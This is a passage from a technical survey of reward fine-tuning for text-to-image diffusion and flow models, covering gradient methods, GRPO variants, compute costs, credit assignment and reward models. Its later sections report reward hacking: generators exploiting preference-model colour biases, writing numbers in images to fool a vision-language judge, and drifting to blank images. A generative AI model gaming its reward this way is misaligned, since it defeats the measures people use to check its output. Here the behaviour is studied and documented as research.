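Gradients exploded as the number of steps grew, and limiting their size helped only partly. DRaFT-LV adds a little fresh noise to each finished image, repeats the last step and sums the resulting gradients. This made learning about twice as fast for 10% more computation. Xu and colleagues had found training on the last step alone very unstable, so its success here may depend on the adapters or other settings.

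Training only the last step still changes the whole process, because every step uses the same weights. When Clark and colleagues switched the adapters on for just the final two steps of sampling, the images barely changed. The adapters had to be active for at least 10 to 20 steps.

Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023) report in *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* that backpropagating through 50 steps of Stable Diffusion would need about 1 TB of memory for a single image. Adapters halve that, and checkpointing cuts it to 15 GB. With the full gradient, though, the model collapsed within two epochs and drew the same image for every prompt. Their method, AlignProp, therefore backpropagates through a random number of steps, between 0 and 50, in each update.

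Their results conflict with DRaFT's on how far back the gradient should go. On their HPSv2 scale, AlignProp reached 3.30, compared with 3.14 for a fixed 10 steps and 2.91 for one step. The two teams used different prompts and training lengths, and neither comparison settles the question. (Prabhudesai's team later withdrew the paper because a newer one, on video models, covers the same ground.)

### How much faster than DDPO?

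Clark and colleagues report that DRaFT maximised the LAION aesthetic score more than 200 times as fast as DDPO, which reached 7.4 after 50,000 scored images. Black reran DDPO for them with the scorer's error corrected.

Prabhudesai and colleagues measured a smaller advantage, finding that AlignProp needed about a twenty-fifth of DDPO's data. On four A100 processors, AlignProp reached an HPSv2 score of 2.8 in 48 minutes, while DDPO took about 23 hours. That target was low, since the original model already scored 2.74 on the training prompts, but AlignProp also finished far ahead, scoring 3.32 on test prompts, compared with 2.93 for DDPO and 2.86 for the original model. People who compared images from the two methods preferred AlignProp's 82% of the time for quality and 64% for fidelity to the prompt, so the higher scores reflected some real improvement.

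Neither comparison includes the later ELBO methods, which also learn from far fewer images than Flow-GRPO. The advantage over the best current methods that use only scores is therefore probably smaller than 25-fold.

### Adjoint Matching and the terms it drops

ReFL, DRaFT and AlignProp increase the reward and rely on early stopping or similar measures to keep the model near the original. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues designed Adjoint Matching to make gradient training end at the tilted distribution. The algorithm samples with the memoryless noise schedule, $\sigma_t^2 = 2t/(1-t)$, and turns the reward's gradient into a target for the velocity at every step.

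Write the change that training has made to the model as $u = -\frac{2}{\sigma_t}(v_\theta - v_{\mathrm{ref}})$. The KL penalty is then the average of $\frac{1}{2}\|u\|^2$, added up over time. Let $g_t$ now be the gradient, with respect to the noisy image $x_t$, of the final reward divided by $\beta$ minus the penalty still to come. (In control theory, the adjoint is this gradient, up to its sign.) The exact calculation carries it one step back towards the noise by

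$$g_{t+\Delta t} = g_t - \Delta t\left[\frac{\partial}{\partial x_t}\Big(2v_{\mathrm{ref}} + \frac{x_t}{1-t}\Big)\right]^{\!\top}\! g_t \;+\; \Delta t\left(\frac{\partial u}{\partial x_t}\right)^{\!\top}\!\big(\sigma_t g_t - u\big).$$

The middle term describes how a disturbance would travel through the original model. The last term accounts for the changes that training has made, because a disturbance also alters the later values of $u$ and the penalty on them. Adjoint Matching leaves out this last term, and what remains is the lean adjoint. Starting from $g_0 = \nabla r(c,x_0)/\beta$, the algorithm carries the lean version back along each sampled trajectory and then minimises

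$$\sum_t \big\|u - \sigma_t g_t\big\|^2 .$$

It treats the trajectory and $g_t$ as fixed data, so the gradient reaches the weights only through $u$. The lean version takes less computation because it doesn't need the derivative of $u$.

The omission doesn't move the optimum because a squared-error loss is lowest when the prediction equals the average target. At the optimum, $u$ is the average of $\sigma_t g_t$ over all trajectories through $x_t$, so the bracket $\sigma_t g_t - u$ averages to zero. Away from the optimum, the lean update is no longer the true gradient of the objective, but Domingo-Enrich and colleagues proved that the update averages to zero only at the optimum. Dropping a random term that averages to zero may also make the updates less noisy near the end of training.

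A simple test uses a single value with a standard normal distribution. If $r/\beta$ rises by 0.5 for each unit increase in the value, the tilted distribution is the same bell curve centred at 0.5. At $t = 0.5$, the original velocity is zero for every $x_t$, the lean adjoint is 0.5 and $\sigma_t^2/2$ is 1. The target velocity is therefore $v_{\mathrm{ref}} - \frac{\sigma_t^2}{2}g_t = -0.5$, which is exactly what a model trained by imitation on the shifted distribution would predict.

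### What Adjoint Matching achieved

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues ran the experiments on a text-to-image flow model they had trained themselves, with ImageReward as the reward. They gave each method roughly the same training time and repeated every run three times. They did not use HPSv2 in training, so its scores show whether the improvement extends to another model of human preference. Variety is the average distance between images for the same prompt, measured with the DreamSim network. All the images in this table come from an ODE sampler.

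| Method | Match to prompt (ClipScore) | HPSv2 | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 28.3 | 17.9 | 56.5 |
| DPO | 27.8 | 17.3 | 54.1 |
| ReFL | 30.1 | 23.1 | 32.7 |
| DRaFT, last step | 31.0 | 24.4 | 27.4 |
| DRaFT, all 40 steps | 30.1 | 24.1 | 36.5 |
| Exact adjoint | 29.5 | 21.3 | 48.4 |
| Adjoint Matching, strong penalty | 31.4 | 23.3 | 43.1 |
| Adjoint Matching, weak penalty | 31.7 | 24.5 | 37.2 |

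With the weak penalty, Adjoint Matching scored about the same as one-step DRaFT on HPSv2 and kept far more variety. It beat full DRaFT mainly at following the prompt, since the differences in HPSv2 and variety were within the margin of error. Adjoint Matching still lost a quarter to a third of the original variety, although Domingo-Enrich and colleagues describe it as retaining diversity. Its clearest practical benefit is that the user can choose the trade-off in advance by setting $\beta$, rather than having to decide when to stop training, as with DRaFT.

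### Cheaper ways to carry the gradient back

Adjoint Matching still has to carry a gradient through every step. *Efficient Adjoint Matching for Fine-tuning Diffusion Models* (2026) reformulates the control problem with a different base process and terminal cost, and reports comparable or better results with up to four times faster convergence.

Wang, Niu and colleagues separate sampling from training. Their framework, FlowBP, runs the sampler without gradients and stores every image and velocity. It then recomputes a few velocities with gradients and treats the others as constants. Memory use depends on the number of recomputed steps, and the gradient passes through at most one of the factors that can explode. An earlier method, LeapAlign, replaced the trajectory with two long jumps, which become inaccurate when a single velocity covers too much of the path. On three flow models, FlowBP's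 variants beat earlier gradient methods on most measures of preference, quality and composition.

Passaro, Ruscio and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Endpoint Reward Finetuning*, don't carry the gradient back at all. Their method, SERF, makes an image with an ODE sampler, computes $\nabla r(c,x_0)$ once, and adds fresh noise to the image at several levels. At each level it trains the network towards the velocity

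$$v_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_t,t,c) - \frac{\nabla r(c,x_0)}{\beta}.$$

This assumes that a small change to the noisy image would appear unchanged in the finished one. In the bell-curve example, SERF would move the centre to about 0.62 instead of 0.5, as if $\beta$ were 20% lower. Passaro and colleagues prove that in such simple cases the method still reaches a tilted distribution, but with a different reward strength. The assumption is less accurate for real images. But when they trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore and HPSv2.1, SERF gave better trade-offs between reward, quality and variety than Adjoint Matching and DRaFT-LV. It still worked when the sampler took only five steps per training image.

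The decoder and the reward model add their own computation, especially for video. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes T2V-Turbo, which avoids the long chain by training a video model that generates in one step. It also proposes reward models that score the latent array directly, so the gradient can skip the decoder.

### Rewards without a usable gradient

These methods don't work if the reward has no useful gradient. Flow-GRPO's rewards for counting and legible text, for example, change in jumps and are flat in between. A developer also can't get a gradient from a person, or from a model available only through a company's servers.

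Some of these rewards have smooth substitutes. Clark and colleagues wrote a differentiable version of JPEG compression and rewarded images that changed little when compressed and restored. For objects, they used a detector's confidence instead of its final count. When they trained a model to raise the detector's score for "strawberry", it drew more and more strawberries in a bowl of fruit. This is easier than training it to draw exactly four, because more strawberries always score higher.

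A developer can also train a network to imitate the reward. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) describes LaSRO, which learns such a substitute in the latent space for generators that need only one or two steps. The substitute has its own errors, which training can exploit. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* needs only reward scores, which it compares across slightly different images to approximate the gradient of a smoothed version of the reward.

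### Do gradients find the reward model's blind spots faster?

A gradient gives the direction in which the score rises fastest, whether or not a person would see an improvement. Clark and colleagues deliberately demonstrated this by training a generator to make pictures of mice that an image classifier would label as cats. The mice kept their shape but gained cat-like textures, because the classifier relied heavily on texture.

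The same thing happened unintentionally with ordinary rewards. DRaFT's images first improved, then collapsed into near-copies of one high-scoring picture. Randomly disabling 95% of the aesthetic scorer's units during training didn't prevent this, and adding a reward for variety made the images overly stylised. The best remedy was to shrink the adapters' contribution after training. This worked better than a KL penalty or early stopping when Clark and colleagues used PickScore to evaluate models trained on HPSv2.

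*Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (2025) names some of the biases that training exploits. HPSv2 gives higher scores to images with reddish tones, PickScore to purple images and ImageReward to overexposed ones. Shen, Li and colleagues, who wrote the paper, suspected that training only the late steps, as ReFL and DRaFT-LV do, makes this worse, because those steps control colour and texture. The early steps are hard to train because a one-step prediction from a very noisy image is poor. At $t = 0.95$, the prediction multiplies any error in the predicted noise by $0.95/0.05 = 19$.

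Their method, Direct-Align, adds known noise $\epsilon$ to a finished image and lets the network predict only a small share $\Delta$ of it:

$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_t - \Delta\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c) - (t-\Delta)\,\epsilon}{1-t}.$$

With $\Delta = 0.025$, the same error is multiplied by only 0.5, so the reward model receives a recognisable picture even from a very noisy start. In a test with PickScore on 200 prompts, people found oversmoothed or oversaturated images much more often after training on the least noisy quarter of the process than on the noisiest.

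Shen and colleagues also changed the reward. HPSv2 and PickScore compare a representation of the image with a representation of the text. Their second method, SRPO, scores the same image twice, once with a desired phrase added to the prompt and once with an unwanted one, and uses the difference as the reward. A general bias toward red in the reward model raises both scores, so it largely cancels out. They trained FLUX.1-dev with HPSv2.1. Trained annotators then rated images for 500 prompts, and the percentages are the shares of images rated excellent.

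| Method | HPSv2.1 | Realism | Overall | GenEval | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.289 | 8.2% | 5.3% | 0.678 | – |
| ReFL | 0.298 | 5.5% | 3.1% | 0.656 | 16 |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.296 | 8.3% | 4.7% | 0.636 | 24 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 5.3% | 3.7% | 0.585 | 480 |
| Direct-Align | 0.294 | 5.9% | 3.9% | 0.668 | 16 |
| SRPO | 0.289 | 38.9% | 29.4% | 0.665 | 5.3 |

ReFL, DRaFT-LV and DanceGRPO reached almost the same HPSv2.1 score, and all three had lower overall ratings than the original model. DanceGRPO, which uses a policy gradient, did no better on realism than ReFL and lost the most on GenEval. In this test, ReFL and DRaFT-LV, which pass the reward's gradient back through the image, exploited the reward model with 20 to 30 times less computation, but they did no more damage for the same gain in score. The test used only one generator and one reward model, and Shen's team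 wrote its own code for ReFL and DRaFT-LV.

Direct-Align with the ordinary reward also had lower ratings than the original model, so most of SRPO's improvement must come from the new reward. SRPO raised the share of excellent images more than fivefold without changing the HPSv2.1 score. It was also the only method with a reward aimed at realism, one of the qualities the annotators judged. The new reward depends on phrases that the reward model has learned. Shen and colleagues found grid-like artefacts in the images for "Cyberpunk", which is rare in HPSv2's training data.

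## What do many denoising steps cost, and which of them earned the reward?

Methods that learn only from scores need many images, and generating each image takes many passes through the network. Black and colleagues ran DDPO for about 50,000 images, with 50 denoising steps per image and two network evaluations per step because of guidance. Sampling alone took 50,000 × 50 × 2 = 5 million evaluations. Training went through every step again with the same guidance, which took another 5 million evaluations, each followed by a backward pass to compute the gradient. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as an evaluation, so the whole run was equivalent to about 20 million evaluations. It took about four hours on a TPU v4-64 pod, a cluster of Google's AI processors.

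### Does an image take more computation than a text?

Liu, He and Li write that sampling takes far more computation for diffusion models than for language models because each image needs many steps. The number of steps can't be the whole reason, since a language model makes one pass per token and a long reasoning trace can have thousands of tokens.

The passes also differ in how much they process. Adding a token doesn't change the tokens before it, so a language model can store its intermediate results for them (the key-value cache) and process only the newest token. Each denoising step changes every number in the array, so an image generator has to process the whole image again at every step.

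The table gives a rough estimate of the computation for a language model with 7 billion weights and an image generator with 2.5 billion. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models and newer image generators, performs about two arithmetic operations per weight for every position it processes. A position is a token in a text or a small patch in an image. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium divides an image of 512 by 512 pixels into 1,024 patches. The estimate leaves out the extra work of attention and counts every weight as in use at every position.

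| Output | Steps in sequence | Positions processed | Operations for sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer of 500 tokens | 500 | 500 | 7 trillion |
| Reasoning trace of 10,000 tokens | 10,000 | 10,000 | 140 trillion |
| Image, 10 steps with guidance | 10 | 20,480 | 102 trillion |
| Image, 40 steps with guidance | 40 | 81,920 | 410 trillion |

By this estimate, an image takes 15 to 59 times as much computation as a short answer. But a 10-step image takes about as much as a 7,300-token answer, and a 40-step image about as much as a 29,000-token answer. The common claim is therefore right for short answers but doubtful for long reasoning traces, especially when the language model has more than 7 billion weights.

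A trace also takes longer to generate than its operation count suggests. Its 10,000 passes must run one after another, and each pass reads all the weights from memory to process one token. A denoising step processes 1,024 positions each time it reads the weights, which makes better use of the hardware. Developers reduce text's disadvantage by generating many answers at once.

For both text and images, training takes about three times as much computation as sampling, because it repeats the evaluations made during sampling and adds a backward pass. The ratio between the computation needed for images and for text therefore stays about the same. A language model processes a finished answer in one parallel training pass, while DDPO and Flow-GRPO need a pass for every denoising step. Those passes can also run in parallel if there is enough memory, because the sampler has already stored the noisy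 images. Methods based on the ELBO can use less computation, since their number of training passes can be set independently of the number of sampling steps.

The reward model can take more time than the generator. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* reports timings for Flow-GRPO with different rewards. With ImageReward, generating and scoring the images for one training iteration took 7.9 seconds, of which scoring took 0.7. With UnifiedReward, a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model that ran on eight dedicated GPUs, the total was 56 seconds, of which scoring took 49. Using fewer denoising steps would save little time in that case.

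### Taking fewer steps

In Flow-GRPO, Liu and colleagues generated training images with 10 denoising steps and used 40 only for the finished model. This made training more than four times as fast on all three of their tasks (GenEval, legible text and PickScore) without lowering the final reward. An approximately fourfold speedup is expected, since sampling and training both need only a quarter of the model evaluations. They ran this test without a KL penalty.

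Reducing the number of steps to 5 didn't consistently speed up training further and sometimes slowed it down. A likely reason is that Flow-GRPO's sampler leaves more noise in its images when it takes fewer steps. The noise in the finished image has a standard deviation of 0.08 with 10 equal steps and 0.17 with 5, by the formula from Wang and Yu given earlier.

MixGRPO adds noise only within a short window of consecutive steps. The sampler uses the SDE for these steps, and the policy gradient trains the network on them. The remaining steps follow the ODE and need no training pass because they involve no random choice. The window moves along the trajectory during training and eventually covers every step. With 10 steps and a window of two, for example, training passes would fall by 80%, but the sampler would still run all 10 steps.

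A version called MixGRPO-Flash also saves time on sampling by taking longer ODE steps outside a narrower window. Liu, He and Li report that it cut training time by 71% with comparable results. Ordinary MixGRPO may save much less, since it took about as long per iteration as DanceGRPO when He and colleagues timed them on FLUX.1-dev.

Developers can also start with a model that needs only a few steps in normal use. They usually make such models by distillation, which trains a network to reproduce in a few steps what the original does in dozens. Wu and colleagues trained four-step versions of Qwen-Image and the video generator Wan2.1, using four steps both in training and in normal use. An image takes 4 evaluations, or 8 with guidance, compared with 80 for a 40-step model with guidance.

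However, the longer the step, the more a small change in the network affects the policy. Even with the best division between old and fresh noise, the factor $G^2$ from the earlier KL formula is

$$G^2 = \frac{(t-s)(t+s-2ts)}{s^2},$$

which is 0.2 for a step from 0.6 to 0.5 and 1 for a step from pure noise to 0.5. The importance ratios at long steps therefore spread out after smaller updates, and more of them reach the clipping limits.

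### Learning more from each image

GRPO normally discards its images after each round of training. *OP-GRPO* describes a way to keep some of the best ones. The method stores the highest-reward trajectory from each group if its reward exceeds the lowest in storage. It keeps at most one trajectory per prompt and gradually lowers the stored rewards, so newer trajectories can replace older ones more easily. A minority of the prompts in each batch come from this store. For these prompts, the model generates one image fewer than usual, and the stored image completes the group.

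This saves very little sampling, because a group of 24 still needs 23 new images. The benefit is greatest for prompts the model rarely succeeds on. If all 24 images fail with a reward of 0, every advantage is zero. If a stored success with a reward of 1 replaces one of the failures, the success has an advantage of +4.8 and each remaining failure has an advantage of −0.2.

Old images are harder to reuse than old texts. A language model's log-probabilities have a similar scale at every token, but the Gaussians of the last denoising steps are so narrow that a slight change in the network can make an old image extremely improbable. In OP-GRPO's plots of stored trajectories, the log-probabilities were fairly stable over most steps and then dropped sharply in the last few. OP-GRPO therefore reuses only the earlier part of a stored trajectory and has the current model generate the rest.

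The correction factor for old trajectories is a trajectory's probability under the latest sampling model divided by its probability under the model that produced it. It reduced the share of old samples lost to clipping from over 40% to 11.8%. Removing either the factor or the new ending made training unstable. The factor can't correct for selection, because the store contains only the best image from each group, which is not a fair sample of what the older model produced.

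On three image tasks with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, OP-GRPO reached Flow-GRPO's final scores in an average of 34.2% of the training steps. After 1,020 steps, it scored 0.88 on GenEval, compared with 0.68 for Flow-GRPO, but their best scores were nearly the same (0.96 and 0.95). On a video task, it reached Flow-GRPO's final score in 30.1% of the training time. The share of old samples has to be moderate, because a 5% share made learning only 23% faster, while larger shares sped it up more but made training less stable.

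*SuperFlow* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) aims to generate fewer images for prompts from which the model learns little. It tracks each prompt's average reward $v$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and chooses prompts roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{v(1-v)}$, which is highest at $v = 0.5$. A prompt with an average of 0.5 is chosen about 2.3 times as often as one with an average of 0.95, where nearly all images succeed and there are few failures to compare them with.

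SuperFlow also varies the number of images per prompt, but the paper is inconsistent about how. According to the introduction, prompts with more variable rewards get more images, but under the formula in the methods section they get fewer. In a test with PickScore, a maximum group size of 5 or 6 worked better than 4 or 7. By comparison, Flow-GRPO uses groups of 24.

Chen and colleagues report that SuperFlow used between 5.4% and 56.3% of the original number of training steps, but training time fell by only 5.2% to 16.7%. The reduction in steps is therefore a poor measure of the time saved.

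On legible text, most of SuperFlow's improvement came from multiplying the advantage by a weight that increases with the amount of noise added at each step. With only this weighting, the score was 0.83, compared with the 0.73 that Chen and colleagues measured for Flow-GRPO. With only the change to how prompts and group sizes are chosen, the score was 0.70, and with both changes it was 0.84. On GenEval, each change on its own gave a similar small improvement.

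### Early steps set the layout

Flow-GRPO gives all steps in a trajectory the same advantage, as basic GRPO does for all tokens in an answer. But an early step may determine where a giraffe stands, while a late one sharpens the pattern on its coat.

This order follows from the statistics of images. Any picture can be broken down into patterns that repeat $k$ times across it. In natural images, coarse patterns (small $k$) are much stronger than fine ones, with power proportional to $1/|k|^\alpha$ for some positive $\alpha$. Random noise is equally strong at every $k$. For the straight-line mixture of flow models, *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* gives the ratio of signal to noise as

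$$\mathrm{SNR}_t(k) = \left(\frac{1-t}{t}\right)^2 \frac{1}{|k|^\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha = 2$, a pattern that spans the whole picture once ($k = 1$) becomes as strong as the noise at $t = 0.5$. A pattern that repeats 16 times does so only at $t \approx 0.06$. The picture's overall contrast, which the formula leaves out, shifts these times but not their order.

Giving every step the same advantage can also reinforce mistakes. If an early step gives a car the wrong colour and later steps correct it, a high final score makes every step more likely, including the mistake. The stepwise paper illustrates this uneven progress with two images made from the same prompt. PickScore's rating of the predicted picture dips at $t = 0.86$ for one and at $t = 0.71$ for the other, but both ratings end at about 0.90.

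For a plain policy gradient with a single reward at the end, the shared advantage gives the right gradient on average, although Chen and colleagues describe it as biased. If a mistake matters, trajectories that contain it score slightly lower than others, and over enough images it becomes less likely. The main disadvantage is noise. If ten steps contribute equally and independently to the score, each accounts for only a tenth of the variation, and the other nine-tenths obscures its effect.

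### Scoring an unfinished image

A diffusion model can reduce this noise in a way that an ordinary language model can't, because at every step it already predicts the finished image. For a flow model, the prediction is

$$\hat x_0 = x_t - t\,v_\theta(x_t,t,c).$$

The sampler has to compute the velocity anyway, so the only extra work is decoding and scoring the picture. To judge a half-written answer the same way, a developer would have to let the language model finish it or train a second network to predict its score.

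DenseGRPO and Stepwise-Flow-GRPO, the method in the stepwise paper, both use this prediction to measure progress. Let $t$ count whole steps down to 0, and let $r_t$ be the score of the image predicted from $x_t$. The step from $x_t$ to $x_{t-1}$ then earns the gain

$$g_t = r_{t-1} - r_t.$$

If the score goes from 0.2 to 0.5, then to 0.4 and finally to 0.9, the rewards for the three steps are +0.3, −0.1 and +0.5. Flow-GRPO would give all three steps the same advantage, even though the second lowered the score. The rewards add up to 0.7, the difference between the last score and the first. In Stepwise-Flow-GRPO, all images in a group start from the same noise and therefore have the same first score, so the image with the largest total reward also has the highest final score. Using the scores $r_t$ themselves as rewards would instead encourage predictions that look good halfway through, even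 if the finished image were no better.

The predicted image replaces PPO's second network. If $r_t$ equaled the average final score of all the images that could follow from $x_t$, the gain would be the step's exact advantage. But one-step predictions from very noisy images are blurred, so Stepwise-Flow-GRPO takes five ODE steps from each noisy image to get a clearer prediction before scoring it.

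A step may also make later improvements possible without immediately raising the score. The researchers tried giving each step partial credit for later gains, but this didn't improve the results. Early steps produce larger gains on average, and training was faster when the researchers scaled the gains from all steps together, which preserved this difference, than when they scaled each step's gains separately.

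The extra predictions made generating and scoring the images take 1.8 times as long as in Flow-GRPO with PickScore, and 3.8 times as long with ImageReward. According to the paper, training reached a given reward in a third to a half as many iterations, and total training time fell by 20% to 40%. Stepwise-Flow-GRPO also trained steadily with UnifiedReward, but Flow-GRPO failed with it.

The evidence for better final results is weaker. Of two models trained on PickScore with guidance, the one trained with the stepwise method scored 0.71 on GenEval and the one trained with Flow-GRPO scored 0.68. When the researchers trained on GenEval itself for 400 GPU-hours, the stepwise method reached 0.87, and they list 0.72 for Flow-GRPO. However, Liu and colleagues reached 0.95 with Flow-GRPO, and Choi and colleagues needed 423 GPU-hours on faster processors to reproduce that score. So the comparison with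 0.72 probably exaggerates the benefit of the stepwise method.

Liu, He and Li report that DenseGRPO reaches a PickScore of 23.1, against 22.5 for Flow-GRPO, and scores 0.74 on GenEval, against 0.71. DenseGRPO predicts the finished image in a single ODE step. It also adjusts exploration by adding more noise at the steps where the score changes most.

### Repeating a step to see what it did

Branching methods measure a denoising step's effect by running it several times from the same noisy image, with different noise each time, and finishing each version separately. The resulting images have the same history up to the branch, so their scores can differ only because of that noise and the later steps.

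The sampler can also follow the ODE after the branch, which removes the later randomness, so that differences in score come entirely from the random draw at the branch. A language model could similarly continue a partial answer in several ways and then always choose the most likely token, but this would change the kind of text it writes. The ODE gives the same distribution of images as the SDE, at least in the original model.

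TempFlow-GRPO uses this combination of ODE and SDE steps and, like SuperFlow, gives more weight to steps with more noise. According to the stepwise paper, however, the number of network evaluations grows with the square of the number of steps. Suppose a sampler takes 10 steps and tries 24 versions of each one. Each version of the first step has nine more steps to run, each version of the second has eight, and so on. Without guidance, this takes 10 + 24 × 45 = 1,090 evaluations, compared with 240 for 24 separate images. The additional evaluations provide a separate comparison for every step. A related method, Granular-GRPO, limits the computation by training only the first 8 of 16 steps.

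A tree uses far fewer evaluations because its branches share more of their history. For example, a 10-step sampler that starts with one image and splits every branch in two after steps 2, 4, 6 and 8 ends with 16 images. The first two steps run on one branch, the next two on two branches, and so on up to 16 branches for the last two, which makes 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62 evaluations. Generating 16 images separately would take 160.

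TreeGRPO uses such a tree both to save computation and to assign credit. At each split, it compares the average score of one branch's images with the average for its sibling branches. If the images on one branch average 0.9 and those on the other 0.6, TreeGRPO makes the draw that led to the first branch more likely. Averaging over several finished images reduces the influence of later random draws. Liu, He and Li report that TreeGRPO trained 2.4 times as fast as its baseline with similar results.

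BranchGRPO places its branches more flexibly, putting more where the scores vary most. Liu, He and Li report that it improved alignment by 16% over DanceGRPO and cut training time by 55%. A variant that branches only at critical steps was 4.7 times as fast.

Trees limit exploration. All 16 images in the example share their first two steps, so they probably have similar layouts, and images that separate only after step 8 may differ in little more than texture. Dynamic-TreeRPO therefore adds more noise at the early branches, before the layout is set, and less at the later ones.

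## What are image models rewarded for, and how do they exploit it?

Working out which steps earned a reward helps only if the reward measures something people want. Developers score images in three main ways, and each has a counterpart in language models.

| Reward for images | Where the score comes from | Counterpart for text |
|---|---|---|
| Preference model | A network that has learned from people's choices between images | The reward model in RLHF |
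| Automatic check | A program that counts objects or compares the lettering with the prompt | A check of the answer to a mathematics problem |
| Judge | A vision-language model that answers questions about an image or compares two images | A language model that grades answers |

### Preference models

PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv3 all learn from human comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model, as InstructGPT's reward model did. They differ in their starting networks and training data, according to *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026). PickScore starts from CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, and uses about 500,000 choices that visitors to a public website made between generated images. ImageReward starts from a similar network called BLIP and uses about 137,000 expert judgements of fit to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness. HPSv3 starts from a 7-billion-parameter vision-language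 model and uses about a million comparisons.

*DRM* (Zhang, Yang et al., 2026) compares several such models on four sets of human choices. The table lists how often each model gave the higher score to the image people preferred. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Scorer | HPDv3 | HPDv2 | PickScore data | ImageReward data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRM | 74.0% | 82.2% | 73.4% | 64.1% |
| PickScore | 65.6% | 79.8% | 70.5% | 61.6% |
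| HPSv2 | 65.3% | 83.3% | 63.8% | 65.7% |
| ImageReward | 58.6% | 74.0% | 61.1% | 65.1% |
| CLIP, without preference training | 48.6% | 65.1% | 60.8% | 57.1% |

Zhang and colleagues built their reward model, DRM, from most of the layers of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They argue that CLIP-style networks learn what a picture contains but little about how it looks, whereas a generator has to learn composition and fine detail. A version of the vision-language model HPSv3 about the same size as DRM reached only 66.3% on HPDv3.

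When a single score combines many qualities, training can raise it through whichever quality is easiest to change. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) warns that a generator may exploit brightness, contrast or saturation while ignoring the prompt.

Preference models also become outdated, because most of their training images come from older generators. Reinforcement learning adds to the problem by making the images for each prompt more alike. *HPSv3++* (2026) reports that the standard deviation of HPSv3's scores within a group fell from 1.07 to 0.82 during training. GRPO divides by this standard deviation, so it magnifies whatever differences remain. Two images with scores of 0.501 and 0.499 receive advantages of +1 and −1, just as they would with scores of 0.9 and 0.1.

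The new model, also called HPSv3++, learns from 212,000 further comparisons between images from one recent generator, Qwen-Image, and takes the stage of training as an additional input. The spread of its scores grew from 1.23 to 2.67 during training, but this is weak evidence of better judgement because its developers trained it to spread out the scores of unlabelled images. Its accuracy in predicting human choices is more convincing evidence, at 86.7% on HPDv3 and 76.3% on another test, GenAI-Bench, which are 9.8 and 5.5 points above HPSv3.

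### Automatic checks

For counting, Liu and colleagues used the reward

$$r = 1 - \frac{|n - N|}{N},$$

where $N$ is the requested number of objects and $n$ is the number that a detector finds. For position and colour, the right count earns part of the reward and the right arrangement or colour earns the rest. For lettering, the reward is

$$r = \max\!\left(1 - \frac{d}{L},\; 0\right),$$

where $L$ is the length of the requested text and $d$ is the smallest number of single-character changes that would correct the text in the image. A sign that reads "OPAN" instead of "OPEN" scores 0.75.

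These rewards ignore everything else in the picture. Four smeared giraffes get the same reward as four lifelike ones if the detector recognises them all. The checks are also less exact than checking a mathematics answer, because the count comes from a neural network that can make mistakes, like the detector that classed every toy-like "purple bear" as a teddy bear.

### Vision-language models as judges

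A developer can ask a vision-language model about anything that words can describe. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) turned 10,000 prompts into 182,000 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a requested object is present. A 27-billion-parameter judge answers the questions about each image, and the reward is the share of "yes" answers. *AutoRubric-T2I* similarly replaces a single score with a weighted list of written criteria, so a developer can see why an image scored well.

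When a judge compares two images, its answer may depend on which one comes first, so *Enhancing Spatial Understanding in Image Generation via Reward Modeling* (2026) presents each of its 365 test pairs in both orders and averages the results. Judges can also read text in images, so a generator could influence them by putting writing in the picture.

The strongest judges now predict human choices better than older preference models. *RationalRewards* (2026) presents an 8-billion-parameter judge that reasons about the images. It beat every open model tested that outputs only a score on GenAI-Bench and Multimodal RewardBench 2, and came close to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Because those two models date from 2025, the current leader is hard to identify. *RubricRM* (2026) uses newer models for comparison, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

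Better prediction matters only if it leads to better generators. Ban and colleagues work mainly at Arena, a company whose website lets people vote between images from two anonymous models. They trained a preference model on about 5 million of these votes and used it, together with other rewards, to train the image generator FLUX.2-dev. When they repeated the training with preference models that had learned from fewer votes, the generator improved less. Gemini 3.5 Flash, an independent judge, preferred the trained generator to the original in 53.7% of comparisons with 10,000 votes, 60.7% with 100,000, 61.1% with 500,000 and 64.2% with the full set. The last increase in votes was more than tenfold but added only about three percentage points.

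### Tricks that image models have learned

When Black and colleagues rewarded a model for producing images with large file sizes, it first added sharp edges and fine noise, which JPEG compresses poorly. With further training, recognisable content disappeared and only noise remained, an unwanted result even though the reward measured file size correctly.

Another experiment used prompts that asked for a certain number of animals, and rewarded images when LLaVA's descriptions of them agreed with the prompts. The model learned to write the number in the image instead of drawing that many animals. One image had "sixx ttutttas" written above eight turtles. Such text misled LLaVA about the number of animals, even though the words were barely legible.

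A generator can exploit a reward even when the reward comes from the generator itself. *Improving Text-to-Image Generation with Intrinsic Self-Confidence Rewards* (Kim and Cho, 2026) introduced SOLACE, which uses no outside scorer. It adds noise to a finished image at several levels and rewards the model for predicting that noise accurately. The ELBO estimate uses the same prediction error, so SOLACE in effect rewards images that are already likely under the model. Training all the denoising steps made the model drift towards blank or textureless images, in which noise is easy to recognise. Training only the last 60% of the steps prevented this. Trained this way, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium nearly matched the Large version, which has more than three times as many parameters, on GenEval, legible text and fit to the prompt.

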